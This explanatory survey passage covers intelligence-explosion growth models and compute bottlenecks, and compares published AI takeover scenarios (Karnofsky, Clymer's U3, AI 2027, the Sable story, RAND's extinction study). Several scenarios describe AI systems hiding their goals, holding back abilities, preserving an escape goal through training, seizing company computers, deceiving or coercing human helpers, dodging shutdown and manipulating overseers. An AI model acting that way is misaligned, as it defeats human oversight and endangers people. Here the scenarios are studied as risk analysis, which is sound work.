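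The blog Astral Codex Ten called every number in the model "at best an educated guess and at worst a wild guess". In the blog's tests, changing the inputs easily moved the date of AGI, but the acceleration near the end was hard to remove. It disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped, or if the tasks that machines couldn't do delayed everything else.

Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, and illustrated why with rough arithmetic. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. If the easy ideas have run out by the time of AGI and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, it would take 4 million years of work. A lab that could run 100 million copies of the AGI would get that much work done in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed a month.

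### When automated research speeds itself up

That arithmetic covers only the first doubling. The second may be faster, because better software lets the lab run more copies, or slower, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Most work since 2023 has been about which effect is larger when the lab gets no new chips, because an explosion that needed only software wouldn't be delayed by the time it takes to build factories.

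The usual starting point is a growth equation from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let E be the research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, g:

g = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team works at half the pace once the software is twice as good. (E^λ corresponds to Bostrom's optimisation power and A^β to his recalcitrance.)

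Suppose first that people do all the research. If their number stays the same, A rises but E doesn't, so growth slows. To keep g constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of software efficiency. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Now let machines replace the people. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers a lab can run is proportional to the efficiency of its software, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation for g gives

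g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and growth slows down, even with no loss of researchers or machines. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is steady.

In the following example, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is two thirds, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. If β is 1.5, r is two thirds and each doubling takes 41% more time.

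| Doubling of software efficiency | Time with r = 1.5 | Time with r = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 17 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 24 months |
| First ten together | 26 months | 37 years |

Machines do all the research in both columns, but in the right-hand column they take 37 years to make their software about 1,000 times as efficient, which would be a gradual takeoff by any usual definition.

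The left-hand column would reach infinity after 29 months. As with Bostrom's equation, the software would hit physical limits before then, and r would drop below 1. The research group Forethought guesses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16 before reaching those limits. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that rise would equal six to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

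### Estimating r

Estimating r means comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields started at 0.73 and 0.38.

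Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision research behind some important ideas in language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's own growth from late 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models grew threefold. If two thirds of research money goes on computing, these figures give an r of about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1. This method also misses some research, since OpenAI uses ideas from outside researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, and counting them would raise r.

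In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used estimates from other papers to calculate how fast AI progress could accelerate. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

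They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, about as long as training efficiency takes to double now. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is roughly 360 times as efficient. Nine doublings take 17 months.

The same calculation reaches infinity about two months later, so the end of it is not very reliable. The result depends on λ as well as r. With the same r but a λ of 1 instead of 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. A λ of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if a bigger team made each member more productive. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of this kind unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent.

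However, the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when machines take over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. That works out at 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, and their estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

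Taken literally, the equation implies that such a workforce would speed up research thousands of times overnight. Ho and Whitfill cite this implausible result as evidence against the model. Economists developed the model for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, although even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

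### A threshold for research that people still share

The condition r > 1 applies once machines can do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026, revised September), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked whether progress could start to accelerate by itself before then. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that progress in AI capabilities would speed up even if the number of people and the amount of computing stayed the same.

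The feedback runs from better software to more capable models, from more capable models to more research effort, and from there back to better software. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%, so that doubling software efficiency roughly doubles research effort.

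The paper estimates that the real figure has been about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive when they used a model about 16 points better than the one available in early 2025, when the company released its coding tool. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold, and the paper considers even fourfold very likely an overestimate.

This is some evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the threshold is lower if the return to research is higher. A return of 1.2 to 1.9, which the counts of papers suggest, would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%, and 8% is just below the 9% already reported. The response to new models is also rising, since each new generation helps researchers more than the last. Two of the paper's authors called these estimates "very loose" in an accompanying note published by METR (2026),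 a group that tests AI systems, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

As with Bostrom's equation, an observer might not notice the change when it happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a reproduction number like Yudkowsky's k, and adds that progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

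### Thinking harder or running more experiments

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however many machines are producing ideas. A researcher with a new idea for training models usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. The usual answer is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests, and use small models to predict what will happen in large ones.

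Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its computing per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. A high σ means either can easily replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for a software explosion in each case.

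| Value of σ | What it means | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Thought can replace experiments | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Thought can partly replace them | r × labour's share of research spending above 1 |
| Below 1 | Experiments eventually limit everything | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding, because if ideas got easier to find as software improved, a fixed team of human researchers would already produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. So with σ below 1, even an r of 1.9 would not be enough for an explosion.

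They estimated σ by measuring how much more computing per researcher OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, as computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible. They then replaced raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning training runs about as large as those behind the company's best models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

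An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and the best models need 100 times as much computing to train. A lab responds by buying 100 times as much research computing per researcher. If the amount of computing is what matters, the lab responded strongly to the lower price, and σ is 2. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, because it needs 100 times the computing at a tenth of the price. The lab still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, despite the higher cost, so σ is 0 if full-sized experiments are what matters.

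The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two versions. They had better data for the version based on computing. But if that version were correct, the answer should have stayed the same when they took the size of the best models into account, and it changed completely.

Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, a third as much for research as for training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, where a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. The ratio itself is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing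 in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line, when Whitfill and Wu priced computing another way.

Ho and Whitfill also worked out the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. If computing takes about two thirds of research spending, every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and automated research slows down. The optimistic calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves out this correction, since it assumes that no other bottleneck emerges.

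Progress could still speed up greatly before a limit on experiments stops it from accelerating further. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a version of the economists' formula in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. If that pace held, a month would bring two and a half years of progress at today's rate, though this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers would hardly speed up progress.

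Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that more efficient software could also reduce the computing each experiment needs. This helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same size, but not if the lab uses the gain to train a bigger model and then has to test ideas at that scale. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing to find and check. The transformer, for example, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

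A company could get past the limit by spending the money its AI models earn on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model and expect it to work more slowly. It also requires people to make the chips and pay for the AI models, so progress that relied on it would be less independent of people than progress from software alone.

### Data, difficult tasks and long training runs

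Three other things could slow automated research, though the evidence on them is thinner. One is a shortage of data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. The same is true of much AI research, because an AI agent can change some code and measure whether a model trains faster. In biology, getting the answer may require slow and costly laboratory experiments.

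Another limit is work that machines can't do well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, building on the common complaint that AI research agents collect only the low-hanging fruit. Agents may make fast progress until they run out of the kinds of problems they are good at.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing almost no computing, training becomes only twice as efficient, and progress then falls back to the speed at which people improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". An outsider who saw only its first few months might mistake it for the start of an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion is still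 possible if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

The last obstacle is that a large training run can take three months or more. In the calculation with the tenfold speed-up, a year's progress takes five weeks, so the lab would have to make several years of progress during a single run of that length. It could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use its more efficient software to shorten the runs. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method could achieve.

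Even if none of these obstacles stopped the acceleration, it might be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for progress to accelerate. A lab's software could therefore improve faster and faster while its models improved slowly at work where success is hard to check, such as negotiating or predicting a rival's actions. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a method that makes models learn everything faster.

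### A workforce is not a conspirator

E in these equations stands for an amount of research, whether it is done by a single system, a million copies of one model, or thousands of specialised programs directed by people. Davidson's report defines AGI broadly enough to include many narrow systems working together, and he thought his model fitted that case better than the case of a single general machine. An r of 1.5 is therefore a reason to expect a company's whole stock of AI workers to improve quickly, but not a reason to think that those workers share a goal or that one of them commands the others.

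The software-only models also follow one lab at a time, without its competitors. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader in Chan and colleagues' calculation, three months behind, and neither learns anything from the other. When the leader automates its research, its software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's. When it reaches the tenfold pace some 17 months later, its software is about 11 times as efficient. That is a large advantage, but a government or an alliance of companies with software as efficient as the rival's and 11 times as many chips as the leader could run as many AI researchers.

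The models have no variables for armies, banks or power stations. Davidson said his framework could not predict when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or whether an unaligned AI kills everyone. He believed that by the time AI could do all cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, but this was his own opinion and the model doesn't imply it. Chan and colleagues also warn that people could lose control of such systems, but they base the warning on how existing AI agents have behaved and how hard those agents are to oversee, not on r. The software-only calculations hold the stock of chips fixed for simplicity, which also assumes that the chips' owners never switch them off.

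## 2022 to 2025: Written-out takeovers and how much human help each one needs

Growth models describe what happens inside a laboratory but not how its machines might gain control of anything outside it. Since 2022, several writers have tried to fill in those steps, usually in stories with dates, numbers and characters. These stories aren't evidence that the events are likely, but they show how much each imagined takeover depends on people, because the writer has to decide who rents the servers, who builds the factories and who could have stopped it.

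### 300 million workers without bodies

Bostrom's four-phase takeover required a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs with ordinary human ability could take over if there were enough of them.

For his calculation, he assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used to train it would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run about 300 million copies for one year. Each copy could do whatever a person can do from a computer at home. Their number would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times Google's staff. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

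Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison leaves out the AI systems' main weakness, which is that they would run in buildings that belong to their opponents, while people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations.

He knew this, and he devoted a long appendix to how the AIs might avoid being switched off. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place with servers and factories that nobody will shut down. They might recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them well afterwards, and have those allies rent servers and buy property. They might also pretend to be working for the company that runs them while using its data centre for themselves, or strike a deal with a government.

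Karnofsky thinks people will do most of this for the machines, making many copies of them and putting them in charge of vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons because doing so is profitable. He considers the cautious alternative, keeping human-level AI to a few copies, more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped system would find idle computers everywhere and little competition for them. Even in that scenario, the escaped system recruits a few people to rent servers in their own names.

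Karnofsky's argument supports a claim about AI systems acting together, rather than about the first AGI acting alone. On whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check, he answers that only the total strength of AI relative to that of humanity matters. That is true if the systems of competing companies and countries all take the same side, which he assumes from the start. A single company's 300 million AI copies would face other companies' copies as well as people.

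### A vote of six to four

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, imagined a much earlier takeover in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025). The story starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer and covers about two years. A company uses its models to build better successors and ends up with a far more powerful system called U3, which takes over the company's research. Some of the staff worry that they can no longer follow how U3 thinks, but the company carries on because it is competing with other firms and with China. U3 hides its real goals behind good behaviour, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of the company's computers. It later provokes a war between the United States and China.

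In the story, the company gives U3 work that requires access to the computers that are supposed to contain it, but nobody decides to give it power. The soldiers who fight the war think they are fighting each other, so U3 has no willing allies, even though humans help it enormously.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes the research in far more detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. Each stage has an estimated multiplier, which is how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

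| Date in the story | Multiplier | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | People with AI assistants |
| January 2027 | 3 | People, each managing a team of AI agents |
| March 2027 | 4 | 200,000 copies write the code; people choose the experiments |
| June 2027 | 10 | 250,000 copies; only the best human researchers still help |
| September 2027 | 50 | 300,000 copies; people can barely follow |
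| December 2027 | 2,000 | A superintelligence |

The multipliers in AI 2027 already allow for limits on experiments. In September, the 300,000 copies are each better at AI research than any human and think about 50 times as fast, which makes them equal to 15 million researchers working at human speed. But they speed up progress only 50-fold because the company lacks the computing power to test their ideas. AI 2027 also calls its timing very uncertain, and says improvement during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Although 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, their median dates were later, and they have revised them since.

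Their workforce is much smaller than Karnofsky's, partly because their training runs are smaller. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train. If each copy needs as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumes, the training hardware could run about 1.3 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. A company can run more by using chips it bought for other purposes, but the number of copies still depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train the first AGI.

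The authors estimate that removing all the human researchers in June 2027 would halve the pace of research. OpenBrain could therefore dismiss them all and still improve its algorithms five times as fast as a company without AI. In the story, the AI doesn't take over until mid-2030, about three years after research without people becomes possible.

Politics and construction fill the three years in between. In October 2027 the company has evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 is working against it. A committee of executives and officials votes six to four to keep using it, because the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice, trading favours and making sure that reassuring evidence turns up when the committee needs it. The authors chose not to give it the power to hypnotise people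 with words. They claim the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. During 2028 the American government lets it plan special economic zones, where it directs the human workers building factories through their phones and glasses. By December the zones produce a million robots a month. Even then, the zones grow faster by trading with the human economy than they could alone, as Hall would have expected. In mid-2030, when people are only an obstacle, the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

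By that point, the AI that does the killing is no longer the first AGI or its direct successor. China's AI is weaker than Agent-5 but clever enough to see what Agent-5 is doing, and the two make a deal. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a single successor that is supposedly built to keep the peace but serves both AIs' goals. Even in a story with a very fast software explosion, the leader has to share power with a competitor that was a few months behind.

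The other ending starts from the same meeting. The committee stops using Agent-4, the government merges the leading American projects, and outside researchers help to build systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The AI does not take over, but a few people control it, and the world depends on how they use it. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending. Rodriguez and Cox report that the same team has since published a preferred alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

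### Sable's sixteen hours

Yudkowsky returned to the single-machine scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The middle part is a story about a system called Sable. A company named Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own video version quotes the book's description of how Sable thinks. Sable's chips work as one mind, like 200,000 brains that share their memories, and Sable does as much thinking in sixteen hours as a person could in 14,000 years. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

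Sable shapes its own training so that its goal of escaping survives in the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version find one another, steal the full model and run it on rented servers, paying with stolen cryptocurrency. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* lists other resources, including people who think Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love.

Sable could now try to kill everyone, but it doesn't, because the data centres would soon fail without people to maintain them. It also doesn't make itself superintelligent, because it isn't sure that an improved version would share its goals. Instead, it secretly causes a pandemic of slow, serious illness. People respond by giving it huge amounts of computing power to search for cures, and by replacing sick workers with AI. Sable becomes superintelligent only once it has enough computing power to solve its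 own alignment problem, and it still needs people until it has robots or some better technology.

This reverses the order of the classic argument. For Good and Bostrom, a machine becomes powerful by improving itself. Sable becomes powerful first, with ordinary people supplying the computing and the labour, and its intelligence explosion comes near the end. The machine in Yudkowsky's 2008 story could do without human labour after about a week, but the 2025 machine has to keep a damaged human economy going until it can build a replacement.

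The review's author, Scott Alexander, found the sixteen-hour leap suspiciously convenient. He knew of nothing like Sable's ability to become much smarter by using more chips at once, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had added it to turn a gradual story into a sudden one. He is not a neutral judge, since he rewrote the text of *AI 2027* in a livelier style. The video's makers changed Sable into many separate copies of something closer to a current language model. They argue that a company could get into the same trouble without a breakthrough in design.

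Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) that they chose the plot of their takeover story because it was plausible and easy to write, and they don't defend its details. They offer other openings, including one without any breakthrough, in which AI spreads through the economy until the systems could push humanity aside if they acted together. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, they compare this to predicting a destination more easily than the route, because so many routes lead there.

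*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables and theory where readers would expect evidence. As the title suggests, an argument that every path ends in disaster is hard to falsify, because ruling out one path doesn't weaken the prediction. Many stories can support a conclusion better than one, but only if they don't share the same doubtful step. These all assume that people fail to notice the danger, or fail to act on it, while they can still switch the machines off.

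### Who helps, and do they know?

| Account | One system or many? | How long? | Who does the AI research? | What do people contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of copies, acting together | Not specified | People, then the copies | Build and deploy the copies; some rent servers for them, knowingly or not |
| Clymer | One model, U3 | About two years | People, then U3 | Give it access to the company's computers and overrule the warnings |
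| *AI 2027*, race ending | Hundreds of thousands of copies, later merged with a rival | Three years from automated coding | Mostly AI from mid-2027 | Vote to keep it running, hand it the economy, build its factories |
| Sable | One mind, later many copies | Sixteen hours to start, far longer to finish | People until near the end | Sell it computing, help it out of affection, rely on it in a crisis |

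The first AGI does not take control of the world within days in any of these accounts. Most of the people who help it do not know what they are helping with. Clymer's story comes close to an unaided takeover, because workers whom a machine deceives aren't its allies. The race ending of *AI 2027* does not, because elected leaders openly put the AI in charge of factories and weapons before it turns on them. *AI 2027* summarizes this stage by saying that wide deployment is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

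### How many people does an AI need?

All this help matters because AI depends on a large physical system. Somebody has to fuel and repair the power stations, mine quartz, make chips, replace failed parts in the data centres and drive the lorries that carry everything.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, suggests watching for the point at which AI could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She thought this plausible within five to ten years. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate the date in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra puts the chance that it happens within ten years at more than half. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

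Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their AI isn't good enough, so better AI would make the existing bodies valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He once wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical advance.

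Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years, they would be making about ten million a year and would have made some 20 million in total. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which is 1,200 times that starting rate, or a little over ten doublings. *AI 2027* justifies this speed by pointing to the Second World War, when governments quickly turned car factories into aircraft factories, and by assuming that a superintelligence would manage the conversion better. That may be so, but human workers carry out the conversion in the story.

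The other disagreement is about knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. The workers know many things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that chip companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough system could relearn it by trial and error.

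Lee expects machines to take over 95% or 99% of a typical physical job and leave the rest to a person, as when a worker carries boxes of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. That person has to be on site, so a mine in Chile that needed one would need someone in Chile. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep existing AI systems running. She would like someone to estimate the number properly and track it over time. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a few people it had coerced or won over.

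She also doesn't think AI has to wait for humanoid robots. A superintelligence might direct people and machines in a laboratory to develop tiny self-reproducing devices based on biology, as in Yudkowsky's early story. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades, though any estimate is unreliable because nobody knows how to build such devices.

An AI's need for people is a stronger obstacle to exterminating them than to conquering them. Every human ruler has depended on subjects who grow the food and maintain the roads, and many have ruled people who hated them. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do as it tells them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. To force them to obey, the AI would need a way to punish those who refused, and until it had its own robots, other people would have to do the punishing.

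### RAND's four conditions

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether AI could kill every human if it tried. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

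They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases could plausibly do worse, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, although a deliberate campaign to heat the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases might. Vermeer calls extinction immensely hard to bring about, but not impossible.

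An AI would have to meet four conditions to succeed:

- It must adopt extinction as a goal.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It must persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must be able to carry on without people to support it, since the killing would have to continue after society began to collapse.

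The last two conditions are in tension. An AI that needs human helpers at the beginning must be able to replace them by the end, and each stage of a successful attack removes some of the people who keep the AI running. Sable avoids a quick massacre for this reason. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by having people build the robots first.

RAND's study examined extinction, a much higher bar than takeover. An AI that ruled a few billion survivors would have taken over the world, but the study would not count that as extinction. The team also considered mostly dangers that people already understand, and a system far cleverer than they are might find others. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that a machine could easily cause extinction, but weaker evidence about whether one could seize power.

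### Intelligence and power

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which became the best-known statement of the opposing view. They argued that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have roughly the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge, tools and institutions that earlier people lacked.

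On this view, a cleverer machine is more powerful only if it gets hold of tools, and people can decide which tools it gets. They can give each system only the permissions its job requires, keep records of what it does and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. They can also use AI themselves, so an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that machines would ever far outperform trained people at predicting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, there is a fairly low limit to Bostrom's superpowers of strategy and social manipulation.

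Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to spread slowly, taking decades to transform the economy and spreading most slowly where mistakes can kill people. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to rearrange the whole factory, not just replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

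That gives people time to test a system in minor jobs before they trust it with important ones. Such tests weed out incompetent machines well, but they are less useful against Agent-5, which does every job superbly because good work brings it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded deception as an engineering problem that developers could detect and reduce. Their argument depends more on this view of deception than on how fast companies adopt AI, since slow adoption could still hand control to a system that hides its aims.

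The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Astral Codex Ten separates limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the first kind. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding, and the factories take two more years. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor with the essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. According to *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, the project's case is that AI progress has no strict speed limit and no reason to stop short of superintelligence. Someone could accept this and still expect power stations to need human staff for decades.

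Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which they place between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

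### If nobody has to seize anything

Alexander responds to arguments about access by saying that people will give AI the machinery themselves. Around 2005, he recalls, sceptics said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory, and Yudkowsky's side worked out ingenious ways for it to get access anyway. Companies now routinely connect their models to the internet, and Alexander expects investors to compete to build automated factories for the first superintelligence. He thinks the Sable story has so many hacks and plagues because its authors are still answering the old objection.

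This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a machine could never gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of factories taking 40 years to rewire is also a poor guide to software, which a company can install in an afternoon. Their better point is that people hand over control unevenly. A firm may let an AI answer its email within a week of the AI's release but still not let it run a reactor ten years later.

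The reply also changes the original claim, because an AI that people have put in charge has not seized power unaided. People would need time to agree to the handover, and competitors could use that time to build similar systems and win some of the same contracts. The AI that eventually refused to obey might therefore be a later AGI, or many of them, rather than the first.

Wide use of AI also doesn't always mean that people have lost control. A bank that relies on an AI to answer customers can switch to another supplier, but a bank whose AI wrote all the software that moves the money, and whose human programmers retired years ago, may be unable to switch anything off without closing. Nobody has measured Cotra's number, which is the minimum number of people the machines need. Researchers could also estimate the reverse dependence, such as how many days a power grid, a hospital or an army would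 keep working if someone turned its AI off.

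## 2016 to 2026: What AI researchers say when asked

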